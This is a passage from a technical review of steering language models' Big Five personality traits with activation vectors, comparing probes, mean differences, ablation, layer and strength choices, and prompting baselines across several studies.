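Training adjusts the weights w and the intercept b so that p is close to 1 on the trait texts and close to 0 on the others. The vector w is then used as the steering direction. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, often more than there are texts, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and keeps them all small. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero.

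With continuous scores, a researcher can use linear regression. If sᵢ is a trait score and aᵢ the average activation of all characters with that score, Frising and Balcells fit

sᵢ = w·aᵢ + b + error

by least squares, separately for each trait and layer. Here too, w is the direction. This uses the difference between a mildly and an extremely extraverted character, which a two-way split would discard.

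The regression has few data points, because ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different scores per trait. An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so many different directions can fit the scores perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a direction until it also works on new material. Frising and Balcells tested their directions on adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low scores on each trait. The directions cleanly separated the high-score adjectives from the low-score ones, best in the middle to late layers, and directions for different traits were nearly at right angles.

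The vectors were less useful for steering. They could shift the model's choice between statements and its answers to questionnaire items, but its open-ended answers hardly changed. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect even on the choice between statements. Frising and Balcells judged the open-ended answers by reading them, without a score, and added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the reply and got much larger effects in open-ended text, so how the vector was applied may partly explain the weak result.

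### Why a classifier can point elsewhere

A probe and a mean difference can give different directions from the same activations. In this invented example, each activation again has only two numbers. Three extraverted texts have activations (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2), and three introverted texts have (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the mean-difference vector is (2, 0).

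The first number minus the second is 2 for every extraverted text and 0 for every introverted one. The first number alone doesn't separate the texts, because one text of each kind has a 2. A logistic probe with a very weak L2 penalty therefore learns the direction (1, −1), which gives the second number a negative weight even though its average is the same in both groups. If the second number reflects the length of the text, longer texts also have a higher first number, and subtracting the second number removes this noise.

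| Introverted text | After adding the mean difference (2, 0) | After adding the probe's direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |

Adding the mean difference turns each introverted activation into one of the extraverted ones. Adding the probe's direction also lowers the second number, and moves the first text's activation to a point unlike any in either group. A model steered this way might write answers that are shorter as well as more extraverted. The direction that best distinguishes the texts can therefore be a poor choice for steering.

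More generally, if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

A probe's direction matches that of the mean difference when the activations vary equally in all directions, but usually not otherwise. A strong L2 penalty brings the probe's direction closer to the mean difference if the groups are the same size. A weakness of the mean difference is that it includes anything that differs on average between the groups. If the extraverted texts had been longer, the vector would have made the model's answers longer too.

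### The six-vector comparison

Blas and colleagues ran the largest comparison of vector types for the Big Five. They tested 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the 1,000 statements per trait described above. They recorded activations in two ways. In the first, they asked the model whether a statement described it and filled in "Yes" or "No" as its answer. In the second, they gave it the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and filled in the statement as its reply.

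From these activations, they built six vectors for each trait and layer. Four came from logistic probes, with an L1 or an L2 penalty and with or without an intercept. The other two were mean differences, one for each way of recording the activations. They then increased the strength step by step at every layer until the text stopped being fluent, and noted each vector's strongest effect in the intended direction. They did this for both directions of all five traits, and with the vector added at every token of the reply or at every second, third or fourth token, which gives 560 cases for each test. A vector counted as best in a case if no other had a stronger effect, so a case could have several best vectors.

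| Vector | Activations from | Cases won on the inventory | Cases won in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 probe with intercept | "Yes"/"No" | 19.1% | 0.7% |
| L1 probe without intercept | "Yes"/"No" | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| L2 probe with intercept | "Yes"/"No" | 27.0% | 2.0% |
| L2 probe without intercept | "Yes"/"No" | 27.7% | 2.1% |
| Mean difference | "Yes"/"No" | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Mean difference | full statements | 47.3% | 89.5% |

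The mean difference over full statements performed best, by a wide margin in open-ended answers and a smaller one on the inventory, where ties were common. Blas and colleagues give two reasons. First, mean differences point toward the averages that embody the trait, whereas penalties can distort a probe's direction. Second, activations on a full statement represent its whole meaning, while those on "Yes" and "No" mostly represent agreement or disagreement.

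The table supports the second reason much more than the first. In open-ended answers, the mean difference over "Yes" and "No" did no better than the L2 probes trained on the same activations. The best vector stood out because of the text it came from. The table lacks a probe trained on full statements. The team tried such probes in a preliminary analysis of these and other psychological traits, but dropped them because they classified held-out statements perfectly in only 0.6% of cases, compared with every case for the "Yes" and "No" probes. But accurate classification doesn't imply good steering, as the toy example shows, and a probe that can tell "Yes" from "No" without error may have learned very little about agreeableness.

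The scoring also favoured the winning type, because the open-ended results come from the search for the best strength and so rely on text classifiers trained on the same 1,000 statements. The classifiers were given only the answer, not the situation it responded to, so a vector that makes the model write like the statements will score well whether or not the answer shows the trait in that situation. This could explain part of the gap between 89.5% and 47.3%. The vectors do have real effects, since GPT-5.1 also found large shifts when it later rated the steered text against text from prompted models, but it didn't compare the six types.

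Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared mean differences and probes on the same texts and tokens and found that the two performed about equally, with neither consistently better. The findings of Blas and colleagues are compatible with this, although they present them as a departure. They gave both methods the same activations only in the "Yes" and "No" condition, where the differences in open-ended answers were also small. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested emotions, so it would still be worth comparing both methods on full statements about the Big Five. Until someone does, the mean difference over full statements is a sensible default, because it is simple and has the best results so far.

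### Adding a direction or removing it

A vector can also be used for ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along it. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Sheta, in *Not Neurotic Enough!*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared activation addition, steering with a probe's direction, and ablation on small instruction-tuned Llama models. Only activation addition reliably raised and lowered all five traits, while the other two methods gave partial control at best. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, and neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. *The Steerable Self*, also from ICML 2026, reports that adding a mean-difference vector raised a judge model's scores by about 25% on average at the best layer. Ablation and probe steering produced no reliable change, although all three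 methods peaked at the same layers. The two abstracts describe their experiments in nearly the same words, so they should probably count as one piece of evidence.

Ablation will probably do badly at this task because it can only remove what is already there, and its strength can't be increased. It also sets the component along u to zero, which may not correspond to a low level of the trait. If introverted texts average 6 along an extraversion direction and extraverted texts average 10, an activation at zero is far outside both groups.

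Allbert and colleagues replaced the component of each token's activation along the trait direction with a fixed multiple of the average component on the trait texts. This gives every token the same component along that direction, whereas plain addition shifts all tokens by the same amount and preserves the differences between them.

### Other ways to find a direction

Singular value decomposition can find the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using any trait scores. Frising and Balcells tried this on their characters' activations, but the resulting directions didn't steer the model reliably. At the last token of the prompt, these directions were almost at right angles to the regression directions. Directions computed for different traits also tended to point the same way, which suggests that they captured something unrelated to any particular trait. This is unsurprising,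 because an answer about primary colours and an answer about a difficult decision differ in many ways unrelated to personality.

Other methods intervene on a smaller part of the model. Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, introduced Personality Activation Search, which works on individual attention heads. Its aim is to imitate a particular person's questionnaire answers, so it has to match five trait levels instead of pushing one trait as far as it will go. It has four steps:

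1. Present statements from the person's questionnaire, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and record the output of every attention head.
2. Train a logistic probe on each head using 60% of the examples, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes, and use each probe's weights, scaled to a standard length, as that head's direction.
4. Add the directions to the outputs of those heads while the model runs, and search for the strength between 0 and 10 that best reproduces the person's answers.

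Zhu and colleagues tested this on 300 people chosen to represent more than 300,000 who had taken the IPIP-NEO. They used each person's answers to the 120-item version to predict their answers to the 300-item version. On a five-point scale, the predictions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct were off by an average of 0.88 points per item across the five traits, compared with 1.19 when the prompt contained example answers instead.

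The advantage was smaller in open-ended text. GPT-4o preferred the steered answers in 31% of comparisons and the answers from the prompt with examples in 27%, and called the rest ties. Human judges favoured steering more clearly, by 41% to 21%. The method's directions come from "Yes" and "No". In Blas and colleagues' experiment, directions from these two words also worked better on an inventory than in open-ended answers.

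Steering only certain attention heads may also help keep the text coherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) applies mean-difference vectors only to a few heads that affect style, which produced the desired persona with much less loss of coherence than adding vectors to the whole residual stream.

Sparse autoencoders split an activation into features that a person can try to interpret. Such an autoencoder is a separate network with an encoder, which turns an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used one with 32,768 features at layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They ran the encoder E on the average activations for high-trait and low-trait prompts and took the difference:

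Δz = E(μ₊) − E(μ₋)

They then selected the features that increased most and those that decreased most. If uᵢ is the decoder's direction for feature i, scaled to length 1, the steered activation is

h′ = h + α₊ Σ |Δzᵢ| uᵢ + α₋ Σ |Δzⱼ| uⱼ

The first sum covers the features that go with the trait and the second those that go with its opposite, with α₊ positive and α₋ negative. This is still activation addition, but the vector is built from a few selected features rather than the full mean difference. A search over strengths and numbers of features gave 13 features for extraversion and 39 for conscientiousness.

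Courtis and Hu had two language models and human judges pick the steered text from pairs of steered and unsteered journal entries. They counted a trial of 20 pairs as correct if the judge was right on more than 80% of them.

| Trait | Correct trials, model judges | Correct trials, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
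| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Neuroticism was among the easiest traits to steer here, while Sheta found it the most resistant. The two studies used different models, vectors and tests, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general. Journal entries also give a neurotic writer plenty of chances to complain, which may have made the trait easier to recognise. Courtis and Hu's main results compare steered text only with unsteered text, so they don't show whether selecting features works better than adding the plain mean difference, which is much easier to compute and needs no autoencoder.

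## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

A researcher using a steering vector has to choose which layer and tokens to add it to, and the strength α. These choices interact, since a strength that barely changes the text at one layer can ruin it at another. No theory predicts the best combination, so researchers search for it, and settings that work for one model can fail on another.

### Why middle layers usually work best

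The usual explanation is that early layers mostly process syntax and single words, while the last layers mostly determine the next token. A broad property such as a personality trait should therefore be easiest to change in the middle layers. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for searching only those layers in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*.

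Layer sweeps support the explanation for open-ended text. Blas and colleagues tried every layer of their models and generally found the strongest effects near the middle. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, layer 14 was best for raising conscientiousness and layer 13 for lowering it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that the best layer was most often 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 15 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, although they mostly tried only every fifth layer.

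The pattern disappears on multiple-choice tests. Blas and colleagues saw no clear peak on the inventory, and Frising and Balcells found no systematic difference between layers. An inventory answer is a single letter, which a vector can change without affecting how the model writes. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding a probe's vector at the first layer raised conscientiousness on the inventory from about 4.0 to 4.8. The same type of vector did not raise the score of open-ended answers above 4.1 at any layer. A layer chosen by inventory scores may therefore be a poor one for changing text.

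Steering more layers doesn't necessarily help. Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. In their best runs, adding a vector at layers 16 and 17 produced the right emotion in 74.5% of open-ended answers, with a fluency of 4.3 out of 5. Adding the same type of vector at all 32 layers produced it in 69.9%, with a fluency of 1.6.

### The Fisher ratio

A full sweep is expensive, so Hoppe and colleagues choose the layer where the trait is easiest to read. They project the activations of short high-trait and low-trait sentences onto the steering vector, which gives one number per sentence, and compute the Fisher ratio:

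FR = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the projected numbers in the two groups, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. The method selects the layer with the highest ratio. In this made-up example, each group has three sentences.

| Layer | High-trait sentences | Low-trait sentences | Gap between averages | Sum of variances | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
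| 24 | 4, 8, 12 | 0, 4, 8 | 4 | 21.33 | 0.75 |

Layer 24 has the larger gap, but its groups overlap more, so the method picks layer 12. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, which widens the gap even if the groups are no easier to tell apart. The ratio corrects for this because doubling every activation would leave it unchanged.

A trait that is easy to detect in a layer's activations may still be hard to steer there. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found no relation between how far apart the contrast sets were and how strongly the steered behaviour appeared (r = −0.045). But they compared different behaviours at one layer, whereas the Fisher ratio is used to compare layers for one trait, and their measure ignored the spread within each set. It seems reasonable to use the ratio to shortlist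 a few layers and then try steering at each.

### Hybrid layer selection

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, choose layers by how strongly the model's output reacts to the vector. They use mean-difference vectors scaled to length 1, and their method combines a fixed layer for each trait with another that depends on the prompt:

1. Run the model on neutral prompts with a tiny multiple of the vector added at one layer, and compare the next-token probabilities with the unsteered ones. Repeat this for every candidate layer.
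2. Score each layer by a weighted sum of three quantities: the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities, their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), and the share of prompts for which the most likely token changes. The highest-scoring layer becomes the trait's fixed layer.
3. For each new prompt, find the layer where steering changes the model's output scores the most.
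4. Steer at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the prompt's own layer.

The table shows how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct's trait scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, differ between steering up and steering down. A judge model scored the answers to questionnaire items.

| Trait | Fixed layer only | Prompt's layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.34 | 1.50 | 2.80 |
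| Extraversion | 1.50 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 1.72 | 1.70 | 3.20 |
| Neuroticism | 1.75 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Average | 1.47 | 0.98 | 2.64 |

In Gemma-3-4B, the averages were 2.06 for the fixed layer, 1.6 for the prompt's layer and 2.8 for both. Surprisingly, for neuroticism in Llama, the prompt's layer did almost nothing alone but added 1.25 points when combined with the fixed layer, at a weight of only 0.2. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a small change at a sensitive layer alters the opening of a reply, and that the effect grows as the model continues from its own words. They didn't test steering at two fixed layers, so the gain could come simply from using a second layer. Their scores also measure how much the output changes but not in which direction, so a layer where the vector damages the text could score as well as one where it makes the text more extraverted.

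### Which tokens to steer

Blas and colleagues varied how many of the reply's tokens they steered. In open-ended answers, steering every token had the strongest effects, followed by steering every second token. Whether every third or every fourth came next depended on the model family. They searched for the best strength separately for each spacing, so a larger α didn't make up for the gaps. At the skipped tokens, the vector acts only through attention to earlier, steered tokens. Spacing made no clear difference on the inventory, where the reply was one token long.

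Banayeeanzade and colleagues add their vectors to the tokens of the prompt as well as the reply, which can change how the model processes the question. Steering every token of the reply is the best-supported way so far to change how a model writes.

Steering token by token also lets researchers switch vectors partway through a reply. Blas and colleagues did this in an essay on *Finding Nemo*, where a sadism vector turned the father fish into a torturer for two paragraphs. The transitions were fairly smooth, but the team had to adjust α by hand.

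### What a strength of 1 means

The size of the shift is α times the length of the vector, so α = 1 can produce shifts of very different sizes. Suppose a typical activation at some layer has length 20, and the average activations for high-trait and low-trait texts are 8 apart. A shift of 8 then corresponds to four different values of α, depending on how the vector is scaled.

| What α multiplies | α for a shift of 8 |
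|---|---|
| The full mean difference | 1 |
| Half the mean difference (one centroid unit) | 2 |
| The vector scaled to length 1 | 8 |
| The vector scaled to the length of the activation | 0.4 |

Zeng and colleagues use the full mean difference, and Blas and colleagues use centroid units. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scale the vector to length 1, as do Bhandari and colleagues. A strength of 8 is then 40% of an activation of length 20 but only 4% of one of length 200, so the same strength can produce a different relative shift in different layers or models. Setting the shift to a fixed fraction of the activation's length solves this, but the size of the shift then varies from token to token. Bhandari and colleagues avoid this to keep the shift the same for every prompt.

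Blas and colleagues introduced centroid units because the best strength for a vector of length 1 might be in the tens of thousands, which makes a step-by-step search impractical. But strengths in these units still aren't comparable across different kinds of vector. The best strength for raising conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B's open-ended answers was 9 units for the mean difference over full statements and 163 units for one of the probes.

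The table compares the strengths in different studies.

| Study | What α multiplies | Where it is added | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | vector of length 1 | a few layers, all tokens | about 1 to 8 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | vector of length 1 | all layers, all tokens | about 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | vector of length 1 | two layers, every generated token | 4 to 12 |
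| Frising and Balcells | regression direction | all layers, last prompt token | up to 0.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues | full mean difference | one layer, every token | 0 to 2.5 (range tested) |
| Blas and colleagues | half the mean difference | one layer, every reply token | 9 (best for conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B) |

Steering all layers requires a smaller strength at each layer because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. In a model with 32 layers, adding 0.25 at each layer gives a total of 8 if the vectors all point the same way and no layer cancels them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that even 0.2 to 0.8 at all layers harms text quality. The limit of 0.4 in Frising and Balcells is not directly comparable, because it applies to a different kind of vector, at a single token, in a much larger model. Reusing a published strength therefore requires using the same vector scaling,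 layers and tokens.

### Sweeping the strength

In their sweeps, Blas and colleagues raised α by one centroid unit at a time, gave the model both the inventory and the open-ended situations at each step, and stopped when any of these occurred:

- the average fluency of the open-ended answers fell below 95% of the unsteered level
- more than 5% of the answers fell below 90% of that level
- the answers to both tests stayed exactly the same for three steps in a row

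They then discarded every step that had moved the trait the wrong way or not at all, and kept the strongest remaining score. For conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, the unsteered score in open-ended answers was 3.7 out of 5. The sweep reached 5.0 at layer 14 and 1.4 at layer 13, both with a strength of 9. That strength shifts the activations by four and a half times the distance between the average conscientious statement and the average unconscientious one, so the strongest fluent steering was far outside the range of the texts that defined the trait.

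Other studies set looser or different limits. Hoppe and colleagues allow perplexity to rise by up to 50% and scores on standard benchmarks to fall by up to 25%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues require an average text quality of 4 out of 5 from GPT-4o. Bhandari and colleagues aim for an average fluency of at least 3.5 out of 5, though Gemma-3-4B fell to 3.1 when steered towards low conscientiousness. A looser limit can make a method look stronger because researchers can steer the model further.

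Fluency is also only part of text quality. Blas and colleagues trained their classifier on sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not, so it can pass a grammatical answer that ignores the question. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for answers from prompted models.

Another approach sets the strength separately for each token. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest α that keeps the activation within the range of activations from texts with the target behaviour. It measures Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activations normally vary little, and sets the cutoff at the distance within which 95% of the target texts fall. Averaged over seven datasets, the method steered better than fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 in all six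 models tested. None of the datasets concerned personality, and this cap would probably have ruled out the strongest settings that Blas and colleagues found.

### How linear the response is

Blas and colleagues tested whether the effect of steering grows in proportion to the strength α. For each trait and direction in 13 models, they used the best layer and measured the trait at ten evenly spaced strengths from zero to the best one, which gave 130 series of scores. They fitted a straight line to each series and computed R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains.

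| R² of the straight line | Steered trait (130 series) | Other traits (520 series) |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.95 | 48% | 13% |
| at least 0.85 | 89% | 41% |
| at least 0.75 | 96% | 56% |

The steered trait clearly responds more regularly than the others, but with an R² of 0.85 the response could still be strongly curved. Suppose the effect follows 1 − (1 − t)², where t is the fraction of the best strength. This curve reaches 56% of its final height at a third of the best strength and 89% at two thirds, then rises little. A straight line fitted to ten evenly spaced points on it still has an R² of 0.93. For most traits, then, the score moves fairly steadily with α, but half the strength may give well over half the effect.

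The series from Blas and colleagues also end at the strongest setting that still produced fluent text, so they don't show what happens beyond it. Bas and Novak tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 regardless of text quality. The trait grew more pronounced up to a low to moderate strength and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. This is compatible with the results of Blas and colleagues, who measured only the rising part of the curve. On a test with few possible answers, the rise comes in jumps. When Frising and Balcells had a model choose between extraverted and introverted statements, its choices changed in steps at unevenly spaced strengths.

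### Breakdown, ceilings and uneven responses

When steering is too strong, text often degrades before it becomes gibberish, and the trait it shows can change. Bhandari and colleagues give an example from a model steered towards low conscientiousness, which was asked how it would write an essay for a test. The answer begins with a plan to improvise and copy from the internet, which fits the trait. The wording then becomes halting, with repeated statements that the writer will fail and a complaint that their brain hurts. By the end, the answer sounds more distressed than careless.

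The strength a model can tolerate depends partly on the vector. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples of a vegan persona could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. Some models hardly tolerate steering at all. Blas and colleagues got a valid result for only one of the ten combinations of trait and direction in gemma-3-1b-it, the smallest Gemma model they tested, and they don't know why.

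The table shows how ceilings (scores that start near the end of the scale) limit steering in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores come from Bhandari and colleagues, and the last two columns give the change as a share of the distance to the end of the scale.

| Trait | Unsteered | Steered up | Steered down | Share of room used, up | Share of room used, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 29% | 31% |
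| Conscientiousness | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 47% | 84% |
| Extraversion | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 78% | 71% |
| Agreeableness | 4.2 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 38% | 91% |
| Neuroticism | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 71% | 100% |

Steering raised agreeableness by only 0.3 points but lowered it by 2.9. Reporting only the difference between the two steered scores, here 3.2, hides this imbalance. Ceiling effects explain only part of it. Conscientiousness could have risen by 1.5 points but rose by less than half of that, whereas it fell most of the way to the bottom of the scale. In Qwen-14B, steering towards agreeableness even lowered the agreeableness score, from 3.9 to 3.7.

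Blas and colleagues found a similar imbalance for neuroticism. Across 13 models, the lowest score they could reach ranged from 1.0 to 1.6, and the highest from 3.1 to 4.9. Steering reports should therefore give the change in each direction separately.

### An audit of 53 traits

The broadest evidence on ceilings comes from an audit that Zeng and colleagues published in July 2026. They built mean-difference vectors for 53 traits, including the Big Five, and added them to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at strengths from 0 to 2.5. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The gain is the rise in score between strengths 0 and 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried. They sorted the traits into three groups:

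- natural: an unsteered score of at least 70 and a gain of at most 10
- steerable: an unsteered score below 70 and a gain of at least 10
- intractable: an unsteered score below 70 and a gain of at most 10, or no usable vector

| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
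| General style and personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary school teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Work as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil" because the model refused to write the texts needed for the vector. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model raised the original model's evil score to about 62. Failing to build a vector for a trait therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a direction for it.

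The largest gains were for exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hyperbole gained 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Traits that training already encourages, such as being respectful or goal-oriented, barely moved. Some fell when steered upward, with humour dropping by 27 points and empathy by 8 in gpt-oss-20b. These averages include poorly chosen layers, so they understate the gains possible at the best layer. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, which may have biased the scores of its own answers.

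A full sweep of one trait in Qwen3-8B took almost 10 hours on one graphics processor. To save computation, Zeng and colleagues propose first scoring the unsteered model on 20 to 40 questions and skipping the sweep if the trait already scores 70 or more. This check agreed with the full sweep for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement arises because both use the same cutoff of 70.

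The check is useful only for raising a trait. The audit did not systematically test steering in the negative direction, so a "natural" trait may still be easy to lower, as agreeableness was in Llama.

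## Testing whether the personality has shifted

Researchers disagree about whether activation addition can change a model's personality as well as a good prompt can. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that prompting worked most consistently, while Blas and colleagues found that vectors beat a well-known prompting method in most models. The two groups reached opposite conclusions even on Llama 3.1 8B, which both steered, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. They also built their vectors differently, compared them with different prompts, and asked for different kinds of answer.

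### The PsySET comparison

PsySET is the test framework that Banayeeanzade and colleagues published in October 2025. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, using three kinds of steering:

- prompting, with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with example statements added (few-shot), or with those statements rewritten as a paragraph (descriptive)
- activation addition, at two middle layers or at every layer
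- fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, either to imitate texts that show the trait (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer them to texts that show its opposite (direct preference optimisation, or DPO)

They measured personality with the MPI questionnaire, open-ended TRAIT situations and the essay classifier. Their results for the three other models cover only emotions, so the personality comparison appears to use only Llama 3.1 8B.

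For extraversion, they set each method to the widest range it could reach without damaging the text. Of the prompting methods, few-shot prompting produced the largest gap between extraverted and introverted essays. In the TRAIT situations, it made the answers uniformly extreme, with nearly every item scoring 5 out of 5. Vectors added at two middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on both the situations and the essays. Fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two tests, possibly because the personality data they describe consist of "Yes" and "No" answers to statements, which are much closer to a questionnaire than to an essay.

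Across all five traits, prompting worked better than vectors. Vectors were weak on agreeableness, where they made the tone warmer but didn't reliably produce the helpful commitments that count as agreeable. Even strong prompts did not easily shift neuroticism and agreeableness in the TRAIT situations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suspect that these traits are hard to change because training has made the models so agreeable and calm.

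Two of the three measures are rather crude. The essay classifier was right about 61% of the time on essays it hadn't seen, compared with about 50% for guessing between high and low. The TRAIT answers were one sentence long and often gave the user advice, which leaves little room for personality to show. In one example, a user asks what to do about a teammate who isn't contributing. The model steered towards low agreeableness recommends a private conversation and clear expectations, which an agreeable person might well suggest too.

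### Control of intensity

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also conclude that vectors control intensity more finely than prompts do. Most of their evidence concerns emotions. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's open-ended answers expressed the requested emotion at each intensity the prompt asked for.

| Prompt | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pretend that you are…", no examples | 60% | 64% | 73% | 78% | 80% |
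| "Pretend that you are…", with examples | 77% | 81% | 85% | 88% | 87% |
| "Simulate the language and tone…", with examples | 24% | 66% | 85% | 86% | 86% |

With the first prompt wording and examples, the model still expressed emotion in 77% of answers when asked for very little. The other wording gave a much wider range, although nearly all of the change came between "very low" and "medium". Poor control therefore depends partly on how the prompt is written. Increasing the strength of a vector at layers 16 and 17 from 3 to 5 raised the share of answers expressing emotion from 50% to 75%, and the human raters also saw more emotion at higher strengths.

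The advantage of vectors is less clear for extraversion, where few-shot prompts, vectors and supervised fine-tuning all moved the scores steadily as the intensity increased. Vectors are still easier to adjust, because α can take any value, whereas the effect of a prompt depends on how the model responds to words such as "slightly".

### When a prompt overrides the vector

Frising and Balcells's vectors shifted Llama 3.3 70B's choice among ten statements about extraversion but hardly changed its open-ended writing. The statements included "I make friends easily" and "I have little to say". Five came from the questionnaire used to derive the vectors and five from another inventory, so the test partly checked whether the vectors worked on new material, though for only one trait.

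When the system prompt described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, including negative strengths that should have made it introverted. Frising and Balcells suggest that natural-language instructions dominate changes to the activations. The Bayesian account from Bigelow and colleagues offers a less absolute explanation, that the description gives more evidence for extraversion than the vector can outweigh at the strengths tested. Frising and Balcells couldn't test greater strengths because the model then produced gibberish.

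Frising and Balcells's open-ended questions differed in how much personality they could reveal. One asked for the primary colours, which an introvert and an extravert would list the same way. Another put the model in the role of someone dealing with an unhappy customer, and they note that the role may have overridden the vector. Their result is more useful as a warning about prompts and settings than as an estimate of what vectors can do in free text.

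### Vectors against Personality Prompting

Blas and colleagues compared their vectors with Personality Prompting (P²), a method that Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced alongside the Machine Personality Inventory. In P², the model is given a paragraph describing someone with the trait and an instruction to behave like that person. This corresponds to the descriptive prompts in PsySET.

They steered every trait up and down with each method, and GPT-5.1 scored the answers to the situations from 1 to 5. They combined the ten scores into one:

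Φ = average over the five traits of (score when steered up + 6 − score when steered down)

A perfect method scores 10, and one with no effect scores 6 because the two steered scores are equal and cancel out. Subtracting 6 gives the average gap between steering up and steering down, which is at most 4 points.

| Model | Φ, P² | Φ, vector | Gap, P² | Gap, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.7 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
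| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7.1 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 7.3 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.1 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.6 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.6 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
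| Qwen3 32B | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Vectors outperformed prompts in 11 models, with a Φ 3.6% to 16.4% higher. Blas and colleagues report 11 of 14 because they include Gemma 3 1B, where steering almost always failed. The percentages understate the differences, since even a useless method has a Φ of 6. In Olmo 3.1 32B, where the vector's Φ was 16.4% higher, its gap was nearly twice the prompt's. In Gemma 3 27B, the prompt's gap was twice the vector's.

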